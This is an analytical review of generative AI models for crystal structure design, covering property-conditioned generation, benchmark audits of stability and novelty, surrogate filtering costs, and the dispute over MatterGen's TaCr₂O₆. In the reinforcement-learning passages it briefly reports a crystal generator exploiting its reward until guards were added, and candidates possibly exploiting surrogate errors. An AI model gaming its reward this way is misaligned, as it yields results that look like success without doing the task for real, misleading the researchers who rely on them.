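| Request | Raw outputs that met it, unguided → guided | Share of all outputs that met it and passed every filter |
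|---|---|---|
| Boron at 7.0 Å³ per atom | 20% → 60% | no gain |
| Boron with 6 iron neighbours | modest rise | 0.4% → 0.6% |
| Cobalt with 4 oxygen neighbours | modest rise | 3.3% → 3.3% |
| Copper with 3 phosphorus neighbours | 14% → 43% | 5.8% → 3.8% |
| Copper with 4 phosphorus neighbours | 40% → 46% | 11.9% → 16.3% |
| Copper with 6 phosphorus neighbours | 1.6% → 5.9% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Copper pairs, each atom with 4 phosphorus neighbours | strong rise | no gain |

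Guidance clearly changed the geometry, but it often did so at the expense of stability. De Lambilly and colleagues suspected at first that the unrelaxed energies were to blame. DFT relaxation of a sample of copper–silicon–phosphorus structures ruled this out, since about 96% of them changed by less than 0.01 eV per atom. The researchers now think that guidance may find shortcuts: it produces the right neighbour count without the surrounding structure that makes such a count stable in real crystals. (The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. At the unguided rate, a batch of about 700 would have contained only two successes.)

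Guidance also takes about 4.6 times as much computation per structure, while it raised the raw hit rate by a factor of between 1.1 and 3.7 for dense boron and the three single copper–phosphorus targets. With the same computation, unguided sampling would therefore have produced more hits for all four targets. Even for copper with four phosphorus neighbours, guidance's clearest success, unguided sampling would have produced more than three times as many final candidates. A neighbour count takes almost no time to check, so generating more structures without guidance and discarding the misses is a serious alternative.

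Guidance makes more sense for combinations that MatterGen rarely produces without it. The last request in the table was for pairs of copper atoms inside a phosphorus cage, in a four-element system with no four-element entries in the reference databases. Only 1% of unguided outputs met it. The guided run produced a calcium compound with this arrangement, Cu₂Si₂P₅Ca₃, at 0.175 eV per atom above the hull. One such structure may be enough to give a chemist an idea, although it is above the 0.1 eV threshold that Zeni and colleagues used.

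### Density and diffraction patterns

Density is useful for testing a conditioning method because it follows exactly from the atoms and the cell. *Discovery and recovery of crystalline materials with property-conditioned transformers* (Bone, Walker and colleagues, 2026) used it to test CrystaLLM-π, an extension of the text-based generator CrystaLLM. An encoder turns the requested number into vectors, which the model uses in every attention layer (where it relates each token to the earlier ones). After pre-training, the simpler method of writing the number as digits at the start of the text stopped the model from producing valid crystals.

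The researchers fine-tuned versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and all 653,000 labelled structures. With the two smaller sets, the outputs stayed near the average density whatever density was requested. The best version's mean error was 1.98 g/cm³ with 100,000 labels and 0.72 g/cm³ with the full set. With the full set, requested and actual densities agreed closely ($R^2$ = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). Yet the highest share of outputs that both passed the quality checks and hit the target was only 16.5%.

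MatterGen's model card lists two requirements, enough labels and good coverage, and the density test suggests that coverage is harder to achieve. Bone and colleagues drew their smaller training sets at random, so even 10,000 structures included few that were very light or very dense.

A request can also describe a structure indirectly, through an X-ray diffraction pattern, which records how a crystal scatters X-rays. Chemists use these patterns to identify what they have made. Bone and colleagues gave CrystaLLM-π patterns simulated from 1,500 experimentally determined crystals and allowed 20 attempts at each. The model recovered 49% of the structures, compared with 16% for a version trained without patterns. On MP-20, a standard benchmark of small crystals, its top-ranked answer was correct for 63% of structures, compared with 69% for PXRDGen and 75% for Uni3Dar, two specialised models.

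CrystaLLM-π was also tested on diffraction patterns measured in a laboratory for three forms of titanium dioxide, which share a formula and differ only in structure. It recovered all three, including brookite, which was not in its training data. A diffraction pattern contains far more information about a structure than a single number does, which probably explains much of this success.

### Band gaps, stiffness and magnetism

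Bone and colleagues also requested band gaps between 0 and 12 eV, after fine-tuning CrystaLLM-π on 53,300 labelled structures. Hit rates were lower where there were fewer labelled examples, with a correlation of 0.78 between hit rate and number of examples. At 12.1 eV, the widest band gap known from experiment, no version of CrystaLLM-π produced a valid structure. MatterGen, which the team ran on the same task, also failed at this target. Across all targets, MatterGen produced more valid structures than CrystaLLM-π, but the band gaps of CrystaLLM-π's structures followed the requests more closely.

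The band gap labels are biased because the common form of DFT used to compute them underestimates gaps by 30–40%. A model trained on these labels and given a target of 3 eV will target materials whose measured gap would be about 4.3 to 5 eV, even if its hit rate in simulation is perfect.

For magnetism and stiffness, Zeni and colleagues counted the SUN structures that MatterGen and its competitors found for a given number of DFT property calculations. The thresholds were a magnetic density above 0.2 per cubic ångström and a bulk modulus above 400 GPa. This is a sensible basis for comparison because DFT is usually the step that takes the most computation. After a referee asked for more tests on known compounds, they also checked generated structures that matched experimentally verified crystals absent from the training data, at four bulk-modulus targets.

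A material with a correct DFT value may still not be what the designer wanted. In the second round of review, a referee discussed CaMn₄Fe₃O₁₂, which experiments show is an antiferromagnet. Its neighbouring atomic moments point in opposite directions and cancel, so its magnetic density is lower than it would be if they were parallel. A permanent magnet must also meet requirements that were not in the request. The referee noted that it must resist demagnetisation, which depends partly on the microstructure of the finished material, and must work at the temperature of its application.

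The test that combined magnetic density with supply-chain risk mixed an estimated property with an exact one. Its risk score, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, measures how concentrated production is among a few suppliers. A program computes it from the chemical formula and a table of values for the elements. The request may have worked so well on cobalt and gadolinium because the model only had to learn which elements score badly.

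To meet property targets, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MatMind*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on labelled crystals and then applied reinforcement learning. They scored 500 SUN candidates before and after the reinforcement learning. For band gaps above 5 eV, with about 6,000 suitable training examples, the share that met the target rose from 18.0% to 34.8%. For a bulk modulus near 300 GPa, with about 600 examples, it rose from 12.8% to 26.8%.

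Their most difficult target was a magnetisation density of at least 0.2 Bohr magnetons (the standard unit of atomic magnetism) per cubic ångström. Only 21 of more than 600,000 training entries met it. Six of 500 candidates met it before reinforcement learning and 26 afterwards. The improvement is probably real, but the counts are so small that it could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

Yao and colleagues conclude that their method works equally well with very sparse data, and put the difference between the tasks at four orders of magnitude. That figure is too high because they compare the share of magnets in the training data with the share of successful outputs in the other two tasks. In absolute numbers, the gap is still large, at 21 examples versus about 600 or 6,000.

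The magnet result also depends on the scorer. The researchers used no new DFT calculations for training, so the reward must have come from a fast predictor, and unless DFT confirms the 26 hits, some may be the predictor's errors. Two of the highlighted structures, Gd₂FeIr and Gd₂MnCo₃, illustrate the referee's point about magnetic order. In known alloys of gadolinium with iron or cobalt, the gadolinium moments usually oppose those of the other metal, so a calculation that assumed parallel moments would overestimate the magnetisation. Gd₂MnCo₃ also contains both elements that MatterGen almost eliminated when the request included supply-chain risk.

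### From many candidates to a few

Some studies report how many outputs pass each of a series of filters instead of a single hit rate. For solar cells, Bone and colleagues fine-tuned CrystaLLM-π on 5,350 structures labelled with a theoretical limit on efficiency, and requested 33.2%, the highest value in that set. Of 100,000 outputs, 16,463 were valid, stable, unique and structurally different from the fine-tuning set. The surrogate model ALIGNN predicted that 1,546 of these, fewer than one in ten, would have efficiencies above 20%, a threshold well below the request.

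The team then chose 30 candidates for DFT, favouring high predicted efficiency and low supply risk. They highlight four, three of which kept an efficiency above 20%. The fourth, a rubidium–niobium bromide, dropped to 13.3% because the surrogate did not capture a detail of its electronic structure that makes it absorb light poorly.

One of the successes, Cs₂NaInAs₂, has a reported energy of 0.605 eV per atom below the hull. A new compound that much more stable than all known competing phases would be extraordinary. Missing or inconsistently calculated reference phases seem a more likely explanation, and someone should check for these errors before treating the compound as a discovery.

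*Inverse Design of Novel Antiferromagnets Through Symmetry-aware Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for antiferromagnets with SG-CDVAE, a generator that learns space groups together with structures. According to the trade news site AZoM, the search began with about 110,000 generated crystals. An interatomic potential removed the implausible ones, classifiers selected likely antiferromagnets, and a symmetry threshold left 80. In DFT calculations, antiferromagnetic order had the lowest energy in seven of the 80, all on the convex hull. Four of the seven also passed a test of whether their atoms return to their places after a small displacement.

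These four are reasonable candidates for synthesis, but they provide little evidence about control. The generator handled symmetry, and candidates were selected for antiferromagnetism afterwards. DFT confirmed only 9% of the candidates the classifiers selected. It is unclear how much the symmetry-aware design contributed, because there was no comparable run of an ordinary generator with the same filters.

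### Generators that receive their scores

A generator can do much better if it is given the score of each proposal before making the next. *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (Oschinski, Ach and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The task was to find elpasolites with a formation energy below −2.26 eV per atom. Elpasolites are crystals with the formula ABC₂D₆ and a fixed arrangement of atoms. Placing 39 elements on four sites gives nearly two million compositions, of which 3,740 qualify, so random guessing would find about nine in 5,000 attempts.

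After each proposal, the program returned the energy, and GPT-5.4 received the full list of earlier attempts. Over three runs of 5,000 proposals each, it found an average of 3,577 targets, or 96% of them. Three specialised generators from an earlier study had found between 1,511 and 1,726 in the same number of attempts. Oschinski and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the feedback. The specialised models had no record of earlier proposals when sampling, so they often repeated them. A simple regression model that also learns from each returned energy would be a fairer comparison, because it could exploit the same patterns.

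The list of 3,740 targets is also not fully reliable. *Machine Learning Energies of 2 M Elpasolite (ABC$_2$D$_6$) Crystals* (2015) produced its energies with a regression model trained on about 10,000 DFT calculations. That model is less accurate at very low energies, where the targets are. About 6% of the paper's crystals below −1 eV per atom cannot be charge-neutral with conventional charges, so a valence rule like CrysVCD's might exclude them.

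Oschinski and colleagues found further problems with the target list. Swapping elements A and B should not change the energy, but for 688 pairs the regression puts one version below the threshold and the other above it, which affects 18% of the list. Another 262 targets contain noble gases, which rarely form compounds, and GPT-5.4 proposed these only after about 3,100 attempts. The model recovered nearly the whole list, so it partly learned the quirks of the regression. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can search systematically with feedback, but weaker evidence that it can find stable materials.

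*LapidaryEngine* (Ito, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) takes feedback through conversation. A language model turns a loose request, such as for an unreported insulator, into a precise description of a crystal, and a diffusion model generates a structure from it. A fixed program then describes the structure in words, and the language model revises its description in response to comments. In one example, a user asked for a more readily available element than strontium, and the next structure contained calcium instead.

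For the statistical test, the same language model also wrote the comments, but in separate sessions without access to the generating session's log. The test comprised five sets of 200 runs, with five rounds of comments. Average formation energy fell when the target was stability, and average band gap rose when the target was a large gap. However, the same surrogate supplied the numbers for both the feedback and the final scores, so the test could not detect candidates that exploited the surrogate's errors. In the band-gap task, 77.2% of the structures had a formation energy below zero, compared with 77.8% when the feedback contained only predicted numbers. The comments therefore made no visible difference to stability, although they helped raise the band gap.

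Reinforcement learning makes the effect of feedback permanent. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) applies the reward to the steps in which a flow model chooses a crystal's elements. The MSUN rate rose from 13.4% to 45.5% on a community benchmark, but the model also exploited the reward, and the researchers had to add explicit guards to stop it. Yao and colleagues saw a similar gain on requests without a property target, where the SUN rate rose from 42.1% to 65.3% after reinforcement learning.

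A model rewarded only for stability can generate the same stable structure repeatedly. *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore adds rewards for uniqueness, novelty and diversity. Each structure's diversity reward is the difference between the diversity of the whole batch and that of the batch without it, so a near-copy receives almost none. The researchers chose weights of 0.1 for structural diversity and 1.0 for compositional diversity, so the model is rewarded much more for new formulas than for new arrangements of the same atoms.

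### Figures that do not compare

Many of these percentages are not comparable, though they appear to be. LapidaryEngine's 77.2% "stable" structures are crystals that a surrogate model predicts to be more stable than the pure elements, whereas the 75% that Zeni and colleagues reported for MatterGen are crystals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull according to DFT. A compound Na₃Cl with a formation energy of −0.5 eV per atom would pass the first test, even though it would lie 0.55 eV per atom above a mixture of rock salt and sodium.

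Novelty depends just as much on the reference set. Among their 100,000 solar-cell outputs, Bone and colleagues counted 15,462 novel compositions relative to the fine-tuning set, but only 1,809 relative to the 4.35 million structures used for pre-training. LapidaryEngine's novelty rate of 100% comes from a comparison with about 210,000 Materials Project entries, and gives little indication of what the rate would be against a larger collection.

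Even metrics with the same name can be measured differently. CrystaLLM-π has an MSUN rate of 3.6% on a benchmark where structures are not relaxed beforehand, compared with 45.5% for the flow model after reinforcement learning. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but the published numbers alone are not enough to determine how much. The elpasolite result differs from both because it is checked against a complete list of correct answers and does not use a hull.

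Comparisons within a study are safer. Yao and colleagues evaluated MatterGen with the same relaxation and hull calculation as their own model, MatMind. MatterGen reached a SUN rate of 44.3%, about the same as MatMind before reinforcement learning. MatMind's gain over MatterGen therefore comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, and a fair next test would give MatterGen the same training.

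## Audits of stability, novelty and correctness

Generators look much weaker under the same strict test. *LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) applied one set of checks to structures from 12 generators, and none reached a SUN rate of 1%. The generators ran unconditionally, with no request from the user, so the benchmark tests validity and novelty but not targeting. It is also only partly independent, because its authors include developers of eight of the 12 generators: ADiT, SymmCD, PLaID++, Crystal-GFN, two versions of WyFormer and two of LLaMat.

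### Twelve generators under the same rules

All 12 generators were trained on MP-20, which holds about 45,000 crystals from the Materials Project, so the version of MatterGen in this test had far less training data than the main model. Betala and colleagues took 2,500 structures from each generator except CrystalFormer, for which only 1,000 were available.

A structure first had to pass a validity check, which required a readable file, atoms at least 0.7 Å apart, a plausible density and balanced charges. The benchmark then averaged estimates of its energy above the hull from three interatomic potentials (MACE-MP, UMA and Orb-v3). Structures on or below the hull counted as stable, and those up to 0.1 eV per atom above it as metastable. The hull and the novelty check both used LeMat-Bulk, a collection of about five million structures with DFT results.

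| Source of structures | Valid | Novel | Stable | Metastable | SUN structures, of 2,500 | MSUN rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 95.7% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 36.0% | 2 | 15.8% |
| PLaID++ | 96.0% | 24.2% | 6.4% | 67.6% | 22 | 7.8% |
| DiffCSP | 95.7% | 66.2% | 1.1% | 32.2% | 1 | 9.3% |
| Crystal-GFN | 51.7% | 51.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Known experimental compounds | 96.9% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 63.2% | 4 | 2.3% |
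| Random enumeration | 97.0% | 94.5% | 0.1% | 15.8% | 3 | 14.1% |
| Ion substitution | 99.2% | 1.4% | 7.5% | 78.9% | 1 | 1.2% |

Stability and novelty tend to trade off. PLaID++, a language model trained to prefer structures that interatomic potentials rate as stable, produces the most stable outputs, but they are among the least novel. The last two rows show the same trade-off for two methods that don't use a generative model. Random enumeration fills known structure types with random charge-balanced combinations of elements, while ion substitution swaps elements in stable compounds for chemically similar ones.

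The row of known compounds gives a rough measure of the benchmark's own errors. These compounds are Materials Project entries marked as experimental, yet the benchmark counts four of them as stable, unique and novel (SUN), compared with two for MatterGen. A SUN count this low could consist entirely of errors. Of the 12 generators, only PLaID++, with 22, is clearly above that level.

About a third of the known compounds were neither stable nor metastable by the benchmark's rules, so failing the test does not show that a material cannot exist. Strict stability is especially hard to achieve because a crystal in the reference set cannot lie below a hull built from that set. Its average energy above the hull is therefore zero only if all three potentials place it exactly on the hull.

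### How the hull and the database change the verdict

Betala and colleagues also scored the same structures against MP-20 alone. PLaID++'s SUN rate rose from 0.9% to 11.3%, DiffCSP's count of SUN structures from 1 to 103, and MatterGen's novelty from 70.5% to 83.1%. The smaller database therefore makes generators look better on both stability and novelty.

Crystal-GFN is the most extreme case, with the second-highest SUN rate against MP-20 (143 structures) but no SUN structures against LeMat-Bulk, where its outputs lie on average 2 eV per atom above the hull. Its training rewarded low formation energy, and Betala and colleagues consider it over-optimised for that. It probably generated compositions for which MP-20 contains few competing phases, so even poor structures appeared stable.

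Structures that passed a DFT stability check can also turn out to be unstable when compared against a better database. The ion-substitution set contained only compounds that were on the Materials Project hull according to DFT. Only 7.5% of them were on the LeMat-Bulk hull, although most of the rest were within 0.1 eV per atom of it.

An interatomic potential has a slightly different energy baseline from DFT, so comparing its energies with a DFT hull can change whether a structure counts as stable. Betala and colleagues therefore built a separate hull from each potential's energies and tested the approach on crystals with known DFT results. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted-stable crystals that are stable with the share of stable crystals that the method finds. With a threshold of 0.01 eV per atom, replacing the DFT hull with UMA's own hull raised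 UMA's F1 score from 0.67 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The test crystals came from a database, and accuracy is probably lower on unusual generated structures.

The public leaderboard scores submitted structures without relaxing them further. When Betala and colleagues relaxed them all with UMA, ADiT's stable share rose from 0.1% to 17.6%, and DiffCSP's MSUN rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%. The relaxed figures are more useful to someone who will relax every candidate anyway, while the unrelaxed figures measure how well the generator places atoms.

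Relaxation also corrects some symmetry errors. A program that assigns space groups needs a tolerance for how far an atom may sit from its ideal position. DiffCSP's score for space-group variety fell from 0.40 with a tolerance of 0.5 Å to 0.01 with the strictest setting, so many of its crystals are nearly symmetric but slightly distorted. With the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01 Å, UMA relaxation raised MatterGen's score from 0.14 to 0.32. Known experimental compounds scored 0.68 after the same treatment, so inaccurate positions explain only part of the gap between generated and known crystals.

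### When two crystals count as the same

Checking novelty requires determining whether two files describe the same crystal, even if they use different unit cells. The usual tool is StructureMatcher, from the open-source library pymatgen. It requires the same elements in the same proportions, then tries to lay one cell over the other. By default, edge lengths may differ by up to 20%, angles by up to 5°, and atomic positions by up to 0.3 times a typical spacing, defined as the cube root of the volume per atom.

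For rock salt, this spacing is 2.82 Å, so an atom can be about 0.85 Å out of place and still match. The symmetry check allows only 0.01 Å. A distorted crystal can therefore count as rock salt in the novelty check and as P1 in the symmetry check.

Even with this generous tolerance, StructureMatcher fails to match some known crystals to their database entries. After UMA relaxed the known experimental compounds, the share that counted as novel rose from 3.7% to 13.6%, because the relaxation had moved some structures too far from their entries to match.

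Matching tolerances also affect tests of whether a generator can rebuild a known crystal. Campbell, Romero and Choudhary (2025) ran such tests in *AtomBench*, using superconductors from two DFT datasets, JARVIS Supercon-3D (1,058 materials) and Alexandria DS-A/B (8,253). They trained four models on each dataset and held out 10% of the materials. MatterGen, FlowMM and AtomGPT, a language model from Choudhary's own group, generated the atomic positions and lattice from the composition. The fourth model, CDVAE, was given a compressed encoding of the entire target crystal, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

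The site tolerance was looser here, at 0.5. For rock salt that is 1.41 Å, half the distance from a sodium atom to the nearest chlorine.

| Model | Match rate, Alexandria | Match rate, JARVIS | Position error of matched crystals, Alexandria | Geometric error of all crystals, Alexandria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 63% | 47% | 0.01 Å | 0.24 Å |
| AtomGPT | 50% | 49% | 0.04 Å | 0.52 Å |
| CDVAE | 36% | 36% | 0.42 Å | 1.22 Å |
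| FlowMM | 9% | 3% | 0.38 Å | 1.40 Å |

The usual measure averages position error over matched crystals only, so it excludes the 91% of crystals that FlowMM failed to match. FlowMM scores slightly better than CDVAE on this measure, but its average on JARVIS covers only about three crystals.

Campbell and colleagues therefore added a measure that needs no matching. For each crystal, it lists the average distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour, to its second-nearest, and so on up to the hundredth. Rock salt's list begins with six entries of 2.82 Å, followed by twelve of 3.99 Å. The error for a pair of crystals is the largest difference between their lists, and the last column combines these errors over the test set. FlowMM ranks behind CDVAE on this measure. Because the lists contain only distances, the measure would miss an error in which two elements were swapped.

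AtomBench also included a small test of conditioning. Campbell and colleagues gave AtomGPT and MatterGen the target's critical temperature, below which it superconducts, as well as its composition. This did not consistently improve the reconstructions. On Alexandria, MatterGen's match rate rose from 62.8% to 63.5%, but its geometric error also rose slightly. The critical temperature apparently adds little structural information once the composition is known. The test does not show whether requesting a given critical temperature produces a material that has it, because nobody calculated the outputs' critical temperatures.

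Some of MatterGen's success may come from memorizing test crystals during training. Campbell and colleagues tried to keep test crystals out of the training data by comparing hashes of the file text, which catches identical files but can miss the same crystal written differently. MatterGen had also been pretrained on a large collection drawn from the Materials Project and Alexandria, which may have included some of the test crystals. Its match rate was well above AtomGPT's on Alexandria but not on JARVIS, which is consistent with memorization. However, the larger fine-tuning set could also explain this, and MatterGen's geometric error was lower than AtomGPT's on JARVIS too (0.49 Å against 0.83 Å).

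### Copies, substitutions and new arrangements

StructureMatcher counts potassium chloride and sodium chloride as different materials because their elements differ. But both have the rock salt structure, and chemists have long searched for new compounds by swapping one element for another in a known structure. A generator can therefore achieve a high novelty rate by making such swaps.

Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, measured how often this happens. They took 10,000 structures from each of five generators trained on MP-20, removed those with implausible charges, relaxed the rest with an interatomic potential, and kept those within 0.1 eV per atom of the Materials Project hull. They then used StructureMatcher to identify copies of training crystals.

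For each of the other structures, the researchers looked for training crystals with the same arrangement of atoms. They made two lists, one of crystals with similar cells and atomic positions and one of crystals with the same space group and Wyckoff sites. From each list they chose the three crystals whose elements were most similar to those in the generated structure. They replaced these crystals' elements with the generated structure's, relaxed the results and checked whether any matched the generated structure.

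| Source of structures | Copy of a training crystal | Reachable by substitution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| WyFormer | 26.6% | 59.7% | 13.7% |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% |
| Crystalite | 29.6% | 60.5% | 9.9% |
| DiffCSP++ | 28.7% | 63.0% | 8.3% |
| Held-out MP-20 crystals | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% |

An ordinary novelty check would count 79.5% of these MatterGen structures as new, but substitution can reproduce about three-quarters of those. Cutting every matching tolerance to a quarter of its default raises the share in the last column only from 18.9% to 23.1%.

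Substitution accounts for more of the held-out crystals than of any generator's output, so by this standard all five generators are more original than the database they learned from. But some structures in the last column are only slightly more original than a substitution. One is a training crystal with a nickel atom missing, and another is two training crystals stacked together. Older search programs can make both kinds of change.

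Chemeleon2, which Walsh co-developed, was trained using reinforcement learning with rewards that included novelty and diversity. It produced the fewest copies among the five generators, but most of its other structures are substitutions, and its share in the last column is lower than MatterGen's. These results fit a reward that favoured new compositions over new arrangements.

Generators are least original with highly symmetric crystals. None of MatterGen's cubic structures fell in the last column. Negishi and Walsh counted 2,519 possible combinations of cubic space groups and occupied sites for cells of up to 20 atoms, and the training set used only 120 of them. Many of the unused combinations may be physically impossible, so a fairer sign of missed opportunities is the 43 of them that appear in a database of known inorganic crystals but not in MatterGen's output.

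### Evidence of memorisation

Negishi and Walsh suspect that the models memorise some training crystals. They used the same kind of distance list as AtomBench to compare generated crystals with training crystals. Copies occurred mostly where training crystals were sparse, while structures that were neither copies nor substitutions occurred mostly where training crystals were dense. They conclude that a model learns to interpolate between similar examples when it has many of them, and tends to reproduce them when it has only a few. The share of copies among MatterGen's crystals also rises with symmetry, but the share among the held-out crystals does not.

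This evidence is suggestive, but a match does not prove that a model memorised the crystal. MatterGen has regenerated more than 2,000 verified crystals that were not in its training data. Highly symmetric crystals also have few free parameters, so a model could generate one without having memorised it. Held-out crystals are an imperfect control because the Materials Project merges matching entries, so few crystals appear in both the training and held-out sets. A more direct test would remove certain crystals from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it still generates them as often.

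Such a test would also show when deleting an unwanted crystal from the training data is likely to stop a model from generating it. Deletion should work if the model memorised the crystal, but not if it can infer the crystal from related compounds.

### The criticism of GNoME

The dispute over familiar structures began before most of these generators existed. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME project had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them on the updated hull. GNoME produced candidates mainly by substituting elements in known crystals, with some random structure search, and screened them with neural networks and DFT, so it was not a generator in the sense that MatterGen is.

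In 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's published predictions in a perspective for *Chemistry of Materials*. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many predictions were minor variations on known compounds, and many contained scarce radioactive elements. Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by its claims, and pointed out that laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Those syntheses support GNoME's stability predictions, but they do not show that the materials are useful.

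Current benchmarks would also miss some of these problems. Betala and colleagues deliberately accept toxic, scarce and radioactive elements as valid, and leave users to reject them with a separate supply-risk score.

### Disorder and implausible chemistry

In many materials, two elements share sites at random. At high temperature, for example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which any metal site may hold either sodium or potassium. Typical generators must assign one element to each site, so they can only output an ordered version, perhaps with sodium and potassium in alternate layers.

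An ordered version of a known disordered mixed crystal could lie close enough to the convex hull to count as metastable. It would also count as novel if the reference database had no entry for the ordered version. Betala and colleagues note that most novelty checks do not handle disorder. The dispute over the compound that a laboratory made from a MatterGen candidate is about whether a known disordered compound was relabelled as new in this way.

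Checks for implausible chemistry can also reject reasonable compounds. SMACT, a widely used charge-balance test, accepts only about 83% of the structures in LeMat-Bulk. It often rejects alloys, compounds of rare-earth elements, and compounds in which atoms of the same element have different charges. Betala and colleagues treat metals separately and use the charges that atoms have in recorded compounds, which raises the share accepted to 94.3%. A user who filters with SMACT loses some realistic candidates before calculating their energy.

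### The cost of filtering

Filtering can make up for a weak generator, but the user pays for it in extra calculations and lost candidates. Suppose 2% of a generator's candidates are stable, and a surrogate passes 90% of the stable ones and 5% of the unstable ones. Of 10,000 candidates, 200 are stable and 180 of these pass. But 490 of the 9,800 unstable ones pass as well, so the share of passing candidates that are stable is

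$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{180}{670} \approx 27\%.$$

The surrogate is right about 95% of the time, yet nearly three out of four candidates that pass are unstable, because there were so many more unstable ones to begin with. A better generator makes the same surrogate far more useful:

| | 2% of candidates stable | 20% of candidates stable |
|---|---|---|
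| Candidates generated | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Stable candidates that pass | 180 | 180 |
| Unstable candidates that pass | 490 | 40 |
| Share of passing candidates that are stable | 27% | 82% |

The user of the weaker generator must run 670 DFT calculations, rather than 220, to confirm the same 180 materials. Both users also miss 20 stable materials that the surrogate rejected. These may well be the unusual ones, since surrogates are least accurate on structures unlike their training data.

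Something similar happened to the randomly enumerated structures in LeMat-GenBench. They had already been filtered with CHGNet, an interatomic potential, to keep only those within 0.1 eV per atom of the Materials Project hull. When they were re-evaluated with the benchmark's potentials and larger hull, only 16% were within that distance, or 29% after relaxation with UMA.

Even so, filtering with CHGNet was enough to make random enumeration, a crude method, competitive. After relaxation, its MSUN rate was 26.5%, compared with 21.7% for MatterGen. Betala and colleagues conclude that the best generators balance stability and novelty better than the simpler methods do, but this result doesn't support that conclusion. It also doesn't show that random enumeration takes less work, because the comparison leaves out the candidates that CHGNet rejected.

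A second surrogate would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the example above, it would reduce the 490 unstable candidates to about 25 and the 180 stable ones to 162, so 87% of the remaining candidates would be stable. But surrogates often learn from the same data, and if two make the same mistakes, the second removes few of the unstable candidates that the first let through. UMA and Orb-v3 share a large training set, which is why Betala and colleagues kept the less accurate MACE-MP in their average.

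## What laboratories made from generated candidates

Laboratories have made very few generated crystals, and it can be hard to establish what they made. To make a solid such as an oxide, chemists usually mix and heat powders, then measure the product's X-ray diffraction pattern. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, a program adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit does not rule out other structures, and two prominent claims of discovery have been questioned for this reason.

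### MatterGen's oxide

For MatterGen's laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues requested bulk moduli of 50, 100, 150 and 200 GPa and generated 8,192 structures for each. They used a mask to exclude 27 elements that were toxic, expensive, hard to obtain or difficult to handle. The mask excluded beryllium and thallium but not lead, arsenic, cadmium or mercury, so it would not work as a general filter for toxic elements.

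| Step | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 32,768 |
| Contain oxygen (oxides are often easier to make) | 7,919 |
| Within 0.05 eV per atom of the hull, by interatomic potential | 2,196 |
| Neither duplicates nor in the reference database | 551 |
| Atoms return to their places after a small displacement | 119 |
| Within 0.03 eV per atom of the hull, by DFT | 75 |
| Chosen by experts | 4 |
| Reported as made | 1 |

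The three failures had different causes. The diffraction pattern of the Mn₃NiO₆ sample matched a known compound, Mn₂NiO₄. Cr₂MoO₆ and LaMoO₄ gave no diffraction peaks after heating to 750 °C, and at 900 °C molybdenum escaped from the samples. A referee in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that chemists had reported making Cr₂MoO₆ at high temperature and pressure in 1978. The novelty filter did not flag it as known because the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimental crystal structures, does not list it.

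The fourth candidate was TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen generated for the 200 GPa request. The team milled chromium with tantalum oxide and heated the mixture to 1,500 °C. They concluded that they had made TaCr₂O₆, but with tantalum and chromium randomly distributed over the metal sites instead of in the separate positions MatterGen had assigned.

The team did not measure the bulk modulus directly. They pressed a diamond tip into the sample at four places, which gave Young's modulus $Y$, the resistance to stretching or compression along one direction. The bulk modulus is then

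$$K = \frac{Y}{3(1-2\nu)},$$

where Poisson's ratio $\nu$ describes how much a material narrows when stretched. Using the DFT value of 0.30 for $\nu$, Zeni and colleagues obtained bulk moduli between 141 and 169 GPa, with an average of 158. They took the highest as their best estimate because the sample was probably porous, which would lower the readings.

The paper's claim that the result is within 20% of the request holds for the highest measured value, which is 16% below the requested 200 GPa, but not for the average, which is 21% below. Both values are further from the 222 GPa that DFT gave for the generated crystal. The result also depends on Poisson's ratio, which nobody measured. The highest reading would give 135 GPa with a ratio of 0.25 and 198 GPa with a ratio of 0.33.

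### The dispute over novelty

Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues that the compound was already known. He presented the objection in a seminar in November 2025 and in a peer-reviewed analysis in April 2026, both titled *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026).

The known compound is TaCrO₄, which chemists first described in 1971. It has the structure of rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium scattered over the metal sites. Its formula per two oxygen atoms is Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂, while Zeni and colleagues reported Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂. Juelsholt shows that the two published structures, which look different, coincide after a 90° rotation. Their cell edges differ by at most 0.6%, and their oxygen positions agree within measurement error.

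MatterGen's developers had tried to prevent this. During peer review, a referee warned that their definition of novelty was inadequate, citing criticism of an earlier project. The developers then added about 117,700 disordered crystals to the reference database and wrote a program to recognise ordered versions of them. TaCr₂O₆ still passed as new even though the database contained disordered TaCrO₄, probably because the two compounds have different ratios of tantalum to chromium.

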